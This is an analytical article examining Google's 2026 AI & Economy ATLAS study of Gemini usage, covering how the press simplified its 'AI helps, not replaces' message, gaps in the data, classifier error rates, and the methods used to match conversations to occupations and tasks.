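# Google's 2026 study finding that AI helps workers rather than replacing them

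## What Google published and what it claimed

The AI & Economy ATLAS (Activity, Task, Landscape, and Adoption Study) is a Google research project that matches records of how people use the company's AI products to the work people do. Google released the first version, v1.0, on July 23, 2026. It covers about 15 million interactions with Gemini, Google's family of AI models, from two weeks in April 2026. An interaction is either one conversation in the Gemini app or AI Mode (the conversational form of Google Search), or one request and its response through the Gemini API, which lets software send requests to Gemini.

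Within a day, news outlets in several countries had reduced the study to roughly one claim, that AI is helping workers, not replacing them. The coverage made the study's support for that claim seem clearer than it is. ATLAS covers what people ask Gemini to do. It has no data on output or pay, or on the hiring and layoffs that would show whether AI is replacing workers.

### The paper and its authors

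Google published a research paper and a shorter blog post on the same day. The paper, *Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0* (Iscenko, Strand and colleagues, 2026), describes the data, the methods and ten early findings. The post, *Understanding the AI economy* (Iscenko and Strand, 2026), presents the highlights to a general audience.

The paper has eighteen authors, twelve from Google and six from Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory. They include Zanna Iscenko, who leads work on AI and the economy in the chief economist's office; Scott Strand, who works in the technology and society team; Fabien Curto Millet, the chief economist; and James Manyika, who heads research, labs, and technology and society. The authors thank two well-known outside economists, Diane Coyle of Cambridge and David Autor of MIT, for their "contributions, guidance, and review".

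*Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0* takes much of its framework from Autor's own research, including a scheme for sorting tasks into routine and non-routine ones and the wording of the prompt used to sort them. Autor was therefore about as well placed as anyone to notice if Google had misused the framework, though his involvement is a different kind of check from a journal's anonymous peer review. In August 2026 a copy of the paper also appeared on arXiv, the public server where researchers share papers. At least two later papers cite it, including one by several members of the ATLAS team.

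### Three wordings of one result

The headline that gave the study its popular meaning was that of the Hindustan Times' *Google Study Says AI Is Helping Workers, Not Replacing Them* (2026). Beside the two texts from Google it looks like this:

| Text | Wording |
|---|---|
| Headline in the Hindustan Times | AI "Is Helping Workers, Not Replacing Them" |
| Blog post by Iscenko and Strand | AI use at work is "broad but shallow", and "so far task automation is uncommon" |
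| Paper by Iscenko and colleagues | "we do not find evidence in ATLAS" for the view that AI will soon automate white-collar work on a large scale and push people out of it |

The paper's wording is the narrowest of the three. It reports only a failure to find evidence in one dataset, ATLAS, which is a poor place to look for it. If a company dismissed its translators and sent their texts to Gemini through a paid API account, the translations would not appear among the classified interactions, because Google did not have the content of paid API requests for this study. The dismissals would not appear in the data either. The headline omits the words "in ATLAS" and presents the failure to find evidence as a finding.

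Iscenko and colleagues come closest to claiming that AI helps workers when they write that their results "offer possible support" for the idea that AI now mainly complements existing work. Elsewhere they warn that a completed conversation does not guarantee that the user reached a goal, saved time or produced anything of economic value. They also say that their data can reveal little about some questions, including whether AI is holding back entry-level hiring.

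The blog post falls between the two, mostly closer to the paper. It says that the study leaves out several large Google products and that methods for observing AI's economic effects are still developing. But it changes the meaning of one finding. According to the paper, *attempts* to automate a task from start to finish make up less than 10% of conversations in non-routine cognitive work, meaning mental work that nobody can fully write down as a set of rules. The blog post says that less than 10% of those interactions "fully automate tasks". That wording describes what happened, which Google did not observe, while the paper's figure describes what users seemed to want. The post's highlights also leave out routine cognitive work, where the paper puts the share of attempts at more than a quarter.

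### The argument about jobs in mid-2026

Google released the study during a dispute over whether AI would replace workers, which AI companies had done much to start. When the journalist Casey Newton interviewed James Manyika in May 2026 for Platformer's *Google's James Manyika is betting that doomers are wrong about AI*, Newton brought up the forecasts of two rivals. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft expected AI to be capable of automating all white-collar work within 18 months, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, predicted very high unemployment. By September, the economics writer Noah Smith was calling the belief that AI would replace workers an article of faith in San Francisco's technology circles. In *AI keeps stubbornly refusing to take our jobs*, Smith (2026) observed that AI companies had spent years announcing that their inventions would make large parts of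 humanity economically obsolete.

Employers had added to the worry over the previous year, when some large companies announced layoffs and said AI had made their staff so efficient that a smaller workforce would be enough, according to 凤凰网's *谷歌研究* (2026), a Chinese report on the Google study. Axios reported in *MIT study challenges AI job apocalypse narrative* (2026) that employers cited AI in 10% of US job cuts in February 2026. Unemployment among new graduates had also risen by 1.6 percentage points in three years, to 5.6% in early 2026, according to SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research.

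It is unclear how much of this was due to AI. A company that cuts staff after hiring too many people has a reason to blame AI, and by spring critics were calling the practice "AI-washing". Axios pointed to Jack Dorsey's explanation for layoffs at the payments company Block. Newton noted in the interview that some chief executives were announcing cuts of 5% to prepare for an AI future, while the heads of the technology companies Box and Palo Alto Networks were asking for more engineers. After employers unexpectedly cut 23,000 US jobs in July, the labor economist Till von Wachter said in Fortune's *AI is changing work faster than the data can keep up* (2026) that AI's role in layoffs is "notoriously hard to pin" down.

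Platformer reported in May that seven in ten Americans opposed the construction of data centers in their communities. The poll wasn't about jobs, and people have other reasons to object to data centers, such as their electricity use. Newton thought much of the fear came from a sense that nobody would help if jobs disappeared. Even so, the share of US adults who had used chatbots rose from 33% in 2024 to 49%, according to one survey cited in the ATLAS paper.

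### Google's interest and the closed data

Google has a large stake in the outcome of this argument. AI Mode has more than a billion monthly users and the Gemini app more than 900 million. The company needs public consent for its data centers, and it needs employers and workers to adopt its products. In the Platformer interview, Manyika said that talk of wiping out half of all jobs was "scaring everybody" and that the fear might keep the technology from having the effect it could have.

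The study is also part of a larger effort. On April 14, 2026, Google and the research group MIT FutureTech hosted a forum on AI and the economy in Washington for officials, economists and industry leaders. Google announced money for research and worker training there, according to Axios' *Inside Google's AI jobs push* (2026). Google's *Bringing people together at AI for the Economy Forum* (2026) opens with the premise that neither the benefits nor the risks of AI are automatic or guaranteed. The July blog post begins with almost the same sentence about outcomes. ATLAS comes out of Google's *AI & Economy Research Program*, whose web page also advertises a commitment of $1 billion to education and job training.

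Manyika, the last of the eighteen listed authors, had taken a firm position before the study came out. Before joining Google, Manyika worked at the McKinsey Global Institute, the consulting firm's research arm, on estimates that technology could automate about half of all tasks but only about a tenth of occupations in full. In the May interview Manyika said that the first number had since risen quickly while the second had hardly moved, and offered to bet against anyone predicting that half of all jobs would disappear within two years. Manyika attributed the gap to coupled tasks, which have to happen together. If AI can do only one of the two, the pair goes at the speed of the slower one, and most jobs are full of such pairs. Manyika said of the actual effects so far, good or bad, that "not much has happened yet", but expected some jobs to decline, others to grow and many more to change.

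Two months later, a paper with Manyika among its authors reached a conclusion that fits this view well. That does not make the numbers wrong or the paper mere advertising. A company that wanted only to sell AI would hardly choose "shallow" as its summary, or report that AI reached just 21% of the tasks in the median occupation with any recorded use. Google's interest matters because a study of this kind depends on many judgments, such as what counts as automating a task and how to label a conversation in which the user wanted several things. Where reasonable people could decide either way, readers would like to see how the result changes when someone without a stake decides.

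Nobody outside Google can currently check the study's labels against the conversations. Google's automated system summarizes each conversation, discards the full text, and merges the summaries into groups. The final dataset contains neither the conversations nor their individual summaries, and only a small team of researchers may use it, supervised by internal privacy groups. There are good reasons for these limits, since people tell chatbots things they would not tell their employer. But an economist who suspects that many requests labeled as drafting were really requests for the whole task cannot take a hundred of them and label them again. Outsiders can examine only the description of the method, the definitions, and the tests that Google reports on its own classifiers. In August, the trade publication LeadDev pointed out in *What 15 million Gemini conversations tell us about AI at work*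 (2026) that this was Google's own data about its own product and that no independent party had audited it.

### How the press read it

Most of the coverage was reassuring. Axios, in *Google: AI adoption at work is broad, but automation remains limited*, reported that AI had yet to become the job-automating force many workers fear. It also interviewed Strand and noted that Google had no logs for business products such as Gemini Enterprise and Google Workspace, which might show more automation. Headlines elsewhere tended to omit such qualifications. PYMNTS's headline, *Global Studies Show Companies Use AI for Collaboration Not Automation*, described how companies use AI, although the sample leaves out most of the products that Google sells to companies. A French headline, *Une étude de Google conclut que l'IA ne menace pas les salariés*, went further, stating that the study concludes that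 AI does not threaten employees.

Several outlets also misreported the study's best-known number. Iscenko and colleagues found use in 68% of occupations, which together account for about 88% of US employment. TechNews' *Google 最新研究* (2026), a Taiwanese report, gave the figure as 88% of occupations, and Allwork.Space's *Google study says AI has reached 90% of U.S. jobs* (2026) gave it as 90% of jobs. The second version is misleading because an occupation is counted once a few dozen people anywhere in the world appear to use Gemini for its tasks. The 88% therefore includes every accountant in the United States, even those who have never used a chatbot.

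LeadDev read the same figures in nearly the opposite way, under the claim that "Google data shows AI adoption stalling". This reading has less support than the reassuring one. Showing that adoption is stalling requires measurements from at least two different times, and ATLAS v1.0 covers a single fortnight. A low share of tasks in April 2026 could mean that adoption has stopped growing or that it is growing very fast from a small base. TechInformed's *Google finds that Gemini is reaching majority of jobs* was probably the most careful of the news reports. It discussed the study alongside a US Census Bureau survey of firms and noted that neither establishes that AI caused productivity gains or changes in employment.

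Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) had already reported in January that AI was mostly helping people do their jobs instead of putting them out of work. Like Google's study, Anthropic's used a sample of conversations with the company's own product, in its case 2 million with Claude.

### A job as a bundle of tasks

All these figures rest on an idea that labor economists have used for more than twenty years, which is that a job is a set of tasks and new technology affects those tasks. In 2003, Autor and colleagues argued that computers take over work that follows explicit rules, such as routine record-keeping, and make people more productive at problem-solving and complex communication. The same person can therefore lose one task to a machine and get better at another at the same time. Google takes its list of tasks from O*NET, a US government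 database that describes several hundred occupations and the tasks each one involves.

The ATLAS team classifies 83% of car mechanics' tasks as manual, yet more than ten thousand conversations in the sample relate to mechanics' work, including testing vehicle systems, rewiring them and inspecting parts for wear. A chatbot cannot fit a new brake disc, but it can help with other tasks. A mechanic who cannot make sense of a test result might photograph it, ask Gemini which fault would produce such a reading, and then check the car. The team classes this as collaborative use, in which AI supplies a draft, a check, ideas or information and a person completes the task. If the mechanic instead gives AI the readings and has it write the whole inspection report for the customer, the team classes that as automation, which means asking AI to carry out a task, or a major part of one, from start to finish.

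Automation in this sense doesn't have to leave the mechanic worse off. Somebody still has to repair the car, and the mechanic can use an hour saved on reports for another repair. Iscenko and colleagues likewise argue that a high rate of task automation does not amount to the automation of jobs, because people are still needed to do the remaining tasks and coordinate them.

Conversely, AI that helps workers can still lead to job losses, which is a bigger problem for the headline. Imagine a garage with six mechanics, where help with diagnosis cuts the average repair from six hours to five. Five mechanics can now do the work of six, so the owner may let one go, leave the next vacancy unfilled, or lower prices and take in more cars. If the sixth mechanic loses the job, economists call it displacement, the loss of jobs, hours or hiring because AI does work that people did. Yet every conversation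 that led to it would count as collaborative. The same conversation can help one worker and lead to a colleague losing a job, because "helping" describes how one person uses AI on one task, while replacing someone is a decision the employer makes afterwards.

The headline covers three separate questions. Google's records can directly show whether people use AI at work, at least for the products they cover. Whether AI helps depends on how long the finished work took and how good it was, and most of that work happens after the user, such as a mechanic, has put the phone away. To find out whether AI replaces anyone, researchers have to look at payrolls, hours and job openings, including those at competitors that lost customers.

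## Which conversations Google counted

The 14,653,926 interactions in ATLAS date from April 6 to 19, 2026. The sample is large enough that chance hardly affects the overall totals, but it could still be unrepresentative.

### Equal samples from unequal products

Iscenko and colleagues took about five million interactions each from the Gemini app, AI Mode and the API. A chat counts as one interaction however long it is, but the API's records don't show which requests belong together, so each request counts separately. An hour-long chat in the Gemini app to rework a report therefore counts as one interaction, while a program that asks Gemini to rewrite 400 product descriptions, one at a time, generates 400.

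The team weighted the interactions so that each of the three products counted in proportion to its real volume in each country. The paper does not give those volumes, though they matter a good deal to the findings about work. By Google's count, work made up 13.5% of conversations in the chat products and 98.8% of API requests. If API requests were a tenth of all interactions, they would supply about 45% of everything labeled as work. If they were half, they would supply 88%, and the findings about "work" would mostly describe software sending requests rather than people typing questions. Iscenko and colleagues treat the two as equivalent in their work statistics and acknowledge that this may hide important differences.

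Google also removed requests from its own staff accounts, requests that produced no answer (because they broke the usage rules, for example) and requests shorter than ten tokens. Tokens are the pieces of text a model processes, often a word or part of one. The length limit mostly removes quick lookups such as "weather Boston tomorrow", but it may also remove some office work, since the chat data leave out attached files. If a lawyer uploads a contract and types only "summarize this", the request is too short to be included. A slightly longer request would stay in the sample, but Google's system would have to work out what it was about without the contract. Because people attach documents more often at work than at leisure, these rules probably remove more work requests than they appear to.

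The privacy rules have a similar effect. Software first removes contact details, financial records, government identifiers and health information, and replaces account identifiers with random ones that cannot be linked to Google's other records. The researchers can still count how many people had a group of conversations, but they cannot look up those people's occupations. After grouping the summaries into clusters, Google discards every cluster with fewer than ten users. The final dataset has 550,407 clusters, averaging about 27 interactions each. Google initially sampled more than five million interactions per product to make up for some of these losses, but the paper does not report how many were lost.

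The ten-user minimum protects people who ask unusual things, but it also removes unusual work. If a small insurer's program sent Gemini 50,000 of the company's own odd claim forms, the insurer would probably count as one user, and all 50,000 requests would be dropped unless at least nine other users were sending something similar. Requests from a thousand people who each wanted one email polished would stay in the data. The rule therefore tends to exclude specialized, repetitive use by software, which is the first place one would look for AI taking over somebody's work.

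The two weeks also included April 15, the US tax deadline, and Iscenko and colleagues warn that tax questions may have made accountants and similar occupations more prominent than usual. A second sample from another season would help check this, but Google's *AI & Economy Research Program* page lists only v1.0, and Axios reported that the company had not decided how often to publish updates.

### What is missing

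The largest gap is paid use of the API, for which Google had only the number of requests from each country. Every API request it classified came from free use. Free and paying users are likely to differ because Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2024) set different rules for their data. Google may use what free users send to improve its products, human reviewers may read it, and free users should not submit anything sensitive or confidential. None of this applies to paying customers, so a law firm with client files to process has more reason to pay than a student or a developer trying out an idea.

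The same terms probably explain why ATLAS has only the number of API requests, not their content, from the European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein), the United Kingdom and Switzerland. In those countries, the data rules for paid services also cover free use.

The missing traffic is very large. On its *Q2 2026 earnings call* in July, Google said its model APIs processed about 22 billion tokens a minute, up from 16 billion a quarter earlier. The Next Web reported in *Google is not losing the AI race, Pichai tells doubters* that nearly 500 cloud customers had each used more than a trillion tokens over the past year. A trillion tokens a year averages about two million a minute, more than any office could type, so most of this traffic must come from software that sends requests automatically. For much of it, presumably no person reads each answer.

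ATLAS also leaves out the products through which many people would use Google's AI at work. Google Workspace, which includes Gmail and Docs, has more than 3 billion users, though not all of them use its AI features. Antigravity, a tool in which AI agents write software, had more than 2.4 million weekly users by July. In their blog post, Iscenko and Strand say the study does not yet reflect some capabilities, including agentic coding, where AI works through a programming job in many steps.

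ATLAS doesn't include logs from Gemini Enterprise or Workspace. Strand told Axios that the team would have loved to use the data, but "it just wasn't even an option for us." That is a respectable reason, since few companies would want Google's economists studying their employees' requests, even in summary. But the omission leaves ATLAS weakest where employers, rather than individuals, decide how to use AI.

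The gaps don't all distort the results in the same way:

| Missing from the classified sample | Probable effect on the results |
|---|---|
| Content of paid API requests | Too little business use and too little automation |
| API content from the EEA, the UK and Switzerland | Too little programming in rich countries |
| Gemini Enterprise, and Gemini app subscriptions that employers buy | Too little work, especially in rich countries; perhaps too little automation |
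| Google Workspace | Too little office work; unclear for automation, since much of the use may be editing and drafting |
| Antigravity | Too little programming and too little automation |
| Google Translate | Too few whole tasks, since people usually want the entire text translated |

ATLAS probably understates both how much people use Google's AI for work and how often they hand it a whole task, but its data cannot show by how much. As an example of business traffic, TechInformed reported that 75% of the records from Anthropic's API customers counted as automation, though under a different definition from Google's.

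### Sorting work from everything else

Google's system first uses an automated classifier to decide whether an interaction is work. This classifier works from the text of the conversation with personal details removed, while every later classification relies on summaries. Google then matches work interactions to occupations and the rest to household activities, so a do-it-yourself repair mistaken for work will end up under an occupation, however well the later steps perform.

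A conversation counts as work only if it involves a task that someone performs "in the course of active employment". Job hunting, interview preparation, academic study and general self-improvement with no link to a business do not count. The definition makes sense for a study that uses official lists of occupations, but it creates a problem for the argument about replacement. If a company dismisses a translator and the translator asks Gemini for help with a résumé, that conversation counts as non-work.

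Many cases are hard to classify even with a clear definition. Iscenko and colleagues give the example of a calculus question, which could come from a student or from a tutor preparing a lesson. Legal research, financial planning and creative writing are ambiguous in the same way.

The 13.5% figure for the chat products is low even for a chatbot. OpenAI's 2025 analysis found that roughly 30% of ChatGPT use was related to work, according to PPC Land (2026). Iscenko and colleagues also estimate that work use represents between 135 million and 260 million monthly users, by applying the work share of conversations to the number of users. This method is unreliable because a person who has nine conversations with Gemini about dinner and one about a spreadsheet uses it for work, even though only a tenth of their conversations are about work. The number of people who sometimes use Gemini for work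 could be well above the estimate.

Google had no text for paid API requests, so the team assumed in its country analysis that all of them were for work. The 98.8% figure for the API appears in the same part of the paper and seems to include that assumption. If so, it combines a measurement of free requests with a reasonable guess about paid ones.

### How far to trust the 13.5%

Google tested the sorter on artificial conversations written by a Gemini model, with 16,050 work requests and 2,751 non-work ones. Some were short fragments, others were long and had messy attachments, and the model had instructions to include typos. The team then repeatedly drew equal numbers of work and non-work requests and checked the sorter's labels, which were right 93.7% of the time.

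That is a good score, but half of the test requests were for work, compared with fewer than one in seven requests in real chats, by Google's count. When non-work requests are so much more common, mislabeling even a small share of them as work can mean that many of the requests counted as work are errors.

If the sorter mislabels 6.3% of work conversations and 6.3% of the others, and *p* is the true share of work, then the measured share is 0.937*p* + 0.063(1 − *p*). Setting this equal to 0.135 gives a *p* of about 0.082, so the true share of work would be about 8% rather than 13.5%. Out of 1,000 conversations, 82 would be work, and the sorter would correctly label 77 of them. It would also label 58 of the 918 other conversations as work, so only about 57% of the 135 conversations labeled "work" would be labeled correctly.

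The two error rates may well differ, which would change the answer a lot. A score of 93.7% on a balanced test means only that the two rates add up to 12.6 percentage points. If the sorter mislabeled 2% of non-work conversations and missed 10.6% of work conversations, the true share would be about 13%, and 87% of the "work" labels would be right. If the rates were swapped, the true share would be about 3%, and only a quarter of the "work" labels would be right. The paper reports only the combined score. Google could largely settle the matter by publishing the two error rates separately for each product, preferably measured on real conversations in their natural proportions.

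The study does contain one check on real conversations. Because Google would not show its users' chats to reviewers, three staff annotators labeled 110 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs. The sorter matched the annotators' majority label 85% of the time. If it mislabeled 15% of work chats and 15% of non-work chats, a set with no work chats would still appear to be 15% work, which is more than Google measured. So at that overall error rate, the sorter would have to mislabel non-work chats less often than work chats, and the "work" group would contain a smaller share of non-work chats than in the 57% illustration.

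I would not rely heavily on 110 conversations from another company's product, though, and the annotators were a poor standard for comparison. Their instructions were less detailed than the sorter's, and they agreed only moderately with one another, scoring 0.48 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The mistakes would also be concentrated in occupations whose tasks people do at home as well. Among Americans, fixing one's own vehicle is one of the ten household activities most over-represented in the chats relative to the time people spend on it. Some of the ten thousand or more conversations that ATLAS links to car mechanics may therefore come from people fixing their own cars. Occupations such as network administration should be affected much less, since few people run a corporate network outside work.

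### What people asked about outside work

Google sorted the rest of the chats into the categories of the American Time Use Survey, in which a representative sample of Americans record everything they did on one day. Leisure and socializing came first, with 26.4% of all chat conversations worldwide, followed by education with 20.7%. Household activities made up 11%, personal care 9% and shopping 5.2%.

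Iscenko and colleagues add that AI conversations span activities that fill about 98% of Americans' waking hours. This figure includes all the time spent on an activity once enough people ask AI about it. For example, if enough people ask Gemini which film to watch, all the hours Americans spend watching films count as covered.

Comparing each activity's share of US conversations with its share of people's time is more informative. Education's share of conversations is almost six times its share of time. Government services and civic obligations, which include licenses, fines, taxes and voting, have a share of conversations nearly twenty times their share of time. For eating and drinking, the share of conversations is about one-eighteenth of the share of time.

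The government figure is high partly because people spend so little time on such matters that even a modest share of conversations gives a large ratio. The tax deadline may also have raised it, since the conversations cover two weeks in April and the survey covers a whole year. The direction of the difference still seems believable, because people have more reason to ask a chatbot about a confusing form than about eating lunch.

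The paper also emphasizes that nearly half of the conversations about medical, legal, financial and government matters take place outside nine to five on weekdays, which Iscenko and colleagues compare to keeping the offices open around the clock. But those office hours make up only 24% of the week (40 of 168 hours) and contain more than half of the conversations, so people ask these questions disproportionately during office hours. The evening and weekend conversations may still be valuable to someone who can't leave work to call an agency.

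### Putting a price on help at home

Iscenko and colleagues then estimate what help at home might be worth. They count only "productive" household tasks, which are those people could pay someone else to do, such as cooking, cleaning, shopping and childcare. The average American spends about 17.8 hours a week on them. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis values this time at $12.02 an hour, roughly the cost of hiring a replacement.

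If AI saved 0.5% of that time, each person would gain a little over five minutes a week. Over a year, the time saved would be worth about $56 per person, or $14.9 billion for all US adults. A 5% saving would be worth about $149 billion.

The paper's executive summary gives another figure, "approximately $100 billion" for an average saving of 30 minutes a week, but the same inputs produce a lower one. Thirty minutes a week is 26 hours a year, worth about $313 per person at $12.02 an hour. The totals above imply roughly 268 million adults, so the result is about $84 billion. Reaching $100 billion would take an hourly value of around $14.40. The team says it did not adjust the $12.02 for the last five years of inflation, so the summary may use an adjusted figure, but the paper doesn't explain the difference.

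A larger problem is that nobody measured the time savings. ATLAS shows that people ask AI about household matters, but not whether they finish sooner. Iscenko and colleagues cautiously assumed savings of 0.5% to 5%, well below the 43% to 64% that another study estimated for online tasks such as shopping. They say this is an assumption when they introduce the calculation, but a few paragraphs later they refer to "these substantial productivity gains" as if they had found them. The dollar figures are best read as what AI would be worth at home if it saved that much time.

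These household conversations, though labeled "non-work", are also relevant to paid jobs. By the paper's definition, a productive household task is one that somebody might do for money. In a guest comment in the paper, the economist Diane Coyle points out that demand for services such as therapy or tax preparation might fall if people use AI to do more for themselves. Services that compete with household work, including childcare and home healthcare, grew from about 11% of US nonfarm payrolls in 1990 to 15.7% in 2025.

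If a family asks Gemini to explain a tax form and then cancels its appointment with a tax preparer, the preparer loses a customer, but ATLAS records a household activity. Other families may have used Gemini for forms they would have filled in themselves anyway, which took no business from anyone. Google's data can't distinguish the two cases, but anyone who looks for replacement only in work conversations will miss replacement that happens this way.

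### Rich and poor countries

Use of the chat products rises with national income. Across countries, 1% more GDP per person is associated with about 0.9% more conversations per person, so a country twice as rich as another has, on average, almost twice as many per person. The fifth of countries with the lowest use have 17% of the population in the data and produce 2% of the conversations, while the fifth with the highest use have 11% of the population and produce 30% of the conversations.

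Raw counts would partly reflect where Gemini is popular rather than where people use AI. Iscenko and colleagues therefore adjusted them with data from StatCounter, a company that tracks which chatbots send visitors to websites. If Gemini has a small share of chatbot traffic in a country, the adjustment raises that country's figure. The correction is rough because StatCounter covers the Gemini app but not AI Mode, and because people who click on many links look like heavier users than they are. But the relationship with income is also strong in the unadjusted numbers.

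Income leaves much of the difference between countries unexplained. Türkiye, Chile, Peru and Brazil rank alongside much richer countries, while India and Russia rank low. Lack of internet access accounts for some of the gap. Counting conversations per internet user instead of per inhabitant nearly triples the figure for sub-Saharan Africa, but the region still does not catch up.

The order changes when countries are ranked by the share of conversations that are for work. Many African countries move to the top, and the United States and the European Union drop toward the bottom. Iscenko and colleagues suggest that where mobile data is expensive, people may save AI for things that earn money, and that people in rich countries may ask more idle questions. They also say the pattern could come from missing data. Employers in North America and Europe may buy more of the business subscriptions that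 ATLAS leaves out, in which case Google could not count many of the work conversations in rich countries.

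## How conversations were matched to jobs and tasks

After Google's sorter labels an interaction as work, the next step is to identify which occupation the work belongs to. This can be hard, as Iscenko and colleagues show with the example of a user who asks for help with "the tax implications of this contract". The user might be a lawyer, an accountant or a business operations specialist, which are three separate occupations in O*NET. The request passes through several steps before it gets a label, and most of those steps could have more than one outcome.

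### From a conversation to a cluster

By this point the request no longer contains any personal details or attached contract. A Gemini model then summarizes the conversation, describing in one or two sentences the professional task the request probably contributes to and listing the specialized knowledge and tools involved. All later steps depend on this summary. "Interpreting the terms of a commercial contract" and "working out the tax treatment of an agreement" would both be fair summaries of the tax request, but the first suggests a lawyer and the second an accountant.

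Next, another model converts each summary into a vector, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. Summaries with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions, so the angle between two vectors measures how alike the summaries are. The tax request should be close to a question about sales tax on an invoice and far from one about rewiring a garage.

Google DeepMind built a tool called OCTO (Observation Clustering and Taxonomy Organisation) to group the vectors. Even five million summaries form about 12.5 trillion pairs, which would take too long to compare, so OCTO uses a shortcut called SimHash. The vectors can be pictured as arrows from the center of a globe, which SimHash cuts in half at random through the center. Arrows on one side get a 1, and those on the other get a 0. After ten cuts, each arrow has a ten-digit code, and OCTO compares only the summaries that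 share a code.

The wider the angle between two arrows, the more likely a cut is to separate them. Two arrows 20 degrees apart have a 31% chance of still sharing a code after ten cuts, compared with 0.1% for two arrows at right angles. One round would therefore miss most of the similar pairs, so OCTO repeats the process with new cuts. After ten rounds, the similar pair would have shared a code at least once with a probability of 97%, and the unrelated pair with a probability of only 1%. (Google has not published its own number of cuts and rounds, so these are only for illustration.)

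This produces a network linking similar summaries. OCTO then merges each summary with its most similar neighbor, merges the resulting clusters with their most similar neighbors, and continues until the clusters reach a target size or the remaining ones are too different to merge. For each of the 550,407 clusters that met the ten-user minimum, a Gemini model writes a title and summary based on a sample of the summaries in the cluster. The model also receives some summaries from similar clusters to help it describe how this one differs.

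From this point on, Google labels whole clusters. If a lawyer, an accountant and a shop owner ask nearly the same question about a contract, their conversations will probably be in the same cluster, and all three will count toward the same occupation.

### From a cluster to a task

Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, one of Google's lighter models, chooses the label in three steps rather than from all 18,797 O*NET tasks at once. It first picks one of 34 broad groups of jobs, then an occupation from that group (there are 1,016 occupation titles in all), and finally one of that occupation's tasks.

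The official classification has more levels, but going through all of them worked poorly in Google's tests. The system can make a mistake at each level, and it never revisits a choice. If each choice were right 90% of the time, five choices in a row would all be right 59% of the time, compared with 73% for three. Google therefore had OCTO sort the occupation titles into 34 new groups, which replace the top three official levels.

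*Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025) explains that each O*NET task statement carries the code of a particular occupation. Google's system therefore has to choose an occupation before it can name a task, even when nothing in the conversation indicates one. Gemini also has to choose one of the listed options.

The choice among the 34 groups may well determine which job the tax request is matched to. If the cluster's summary emphasizes the contract's terms, Gemini may choose a group that contains legal jobs, which rules out accountants if they are in another group. If the summary emphasizes the tax owed, the request may go to accountants. If most other conversations in the cluster are about agreements with suppliers, the whole cluster may go to business operations specialists.

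Google shuffles the options before each choice because language models tend to pick options in certain positions in a list. If accountants always came before lawyers and the model tended to pick earlier options, thousands of tax questions that could fit either occupation would go to accountants because of the order alone. Shuffling doesn't make any single answer more reliable, but it keeps these errors from building up in one occupation.

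Google applies the American classification to conversations from all over the world, and Iscenko and colleagues acknowledge that this makes mistakes more likely where a job has no US equivalent. In France, for example, a *notaire* draws up the contract for a house sale and collects the tax on it. An American notary does neither, so Google would have to match a notaire's question to another occupation, perhaps lawyers. The team argues that most O*NET tasks are general enough to fit anyway.

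### The test on artificial conversations

Users rarely mention their occupation, let alone their O*NET task, so real conversations have no known correct category to check the matches against. To get requests with known categories, Google used the 16,050 artificial work requests that Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite wrote, which also served to test the sorter. For each request, Google gave the model a randomly chosen category from the most detailed levels of the classification and had it write something a worker might realistically send. The team then ran the requests through the summarizing, clustering and labeling steps, with clustering settings adapted to the smaller dataset.

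| Level | Number of options | Correct labels | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major job group | 23 | 71.6% | 4.3% |
| Minor job group | 98 | 58.4% | 1.0% |
| Occupation | 1,016 | 42.5% | 0.1% |
| Exact task | 18,797 | 22.6% | 0.005% |
| Broad task type | 5 | 70.4% | 20% |

Gemini found the right task 22.6% of the time and the right occupation 42.5% of the time. Since each task belongs to one occupation, Gemini can hardly find the right task under the wrong occupation. The two figures therefore suggest that even when it has the right occupation, it finds the right task only about half the time. Iscenko and colleagues point out that 22.6% is more than 4,200 times better than chance, but that is a low bar, because anyone who reads a question about taxes can already rule out fast-food cooks and foresters.

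The broad task types are the five in Autor's scheme of routine and non-routine work. About 35% of O*NET tasks are non-routine cognitive, so a system that always chose that type would be right about 35% of the time on a random sample of tasks. Google's system is right about twice as often, but it still assigns the wrong type to three clusters in ten.

Many of the mistakes are between similar jobs. Gemini confuses management with business and financial operations two to three times as often as expected from the sizes of those groups, and it also tends to confuse sales with office support. These mistakes hardly affect a comparison between office work and manual work, but they matter much more when comparing how much managers and financial analysts use Gemini.

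The scores need careful interpretation because Google scored clusters rather than individual conversations. A label counted as correct if it matched the most common true answer in the cluster, or one of several tied for most common. There were fewer artificial requests than O*NET tasks, so many clusters must have contained requests written for different tasks. In a cluster of five requests for five different tasks, all five answers are tied, and a label that matches any one of them counts as correct even though it is wrong for the other four requests. But mixed clusters are also harder to summarize clearly, which may have lowered the scores. It's difficult to say which effect is larger.

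A more basic problem is that Gemini models both wrote the test requests and matched them to tasks. Given an accountant's task, the model may write a request that mentions the client, the tax form and the deadline, where a busy accountant would type six words. Google asked for fragments and typos, which should help. But the requests may also contain phrasing that another Gemini model can interpret more easily than a real person's. Iscenko and colleagues say they cannot fully measure this bias without inspecting private logs at scale, which they rule out.

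The test can also be too hard. Gemini might start from an accountant's task but write a request about a contract, which fits a lawyer's task at least as well. If the system then chose lawyer, it would lose a point for a sensible answer.

Google found that heavier Gemini models gave similar classifications, but models from one family may share the same biases. Repeating the labeling with another company's model would be more informative, though research on a related problem gives mixed evidence on how much the labels would change. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) cites a study in which GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 rated how far AI could affect each O*NET task and agreed on only 57% to 73% of the labels. But when the paper compared newer models from three companies using its own rating scheme, their task scores correlated at 0.87 to 0.90. Agreement seems to depend a good deal on the models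 and the question, and nobody has published such a comparison for the ATLAS labels.

### What human raters made of the labels

Google also compared its labels with people's judgment. Three staff annotators read the summaries of 120 work clusters, 40 from each product, and chose a job group for each, with at most four minutes per cluster. Gemini's major job group matched the choice of at least two annotators 85% of the time.

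Some of that agreement would occur by chance, so Iscenko and colleagues also report kappa, which is the agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Chance alone would produce agreement on roughly 12% of clusters, so kappa is (0.85 − 0.12) / (1 − 0.12), or 0.83. It could be from 0.75 to 0.85, depending on how one counts the clusters on which all three annotators disagreed. The annotators scored 0.48 on the same scale when they checked the sorter.

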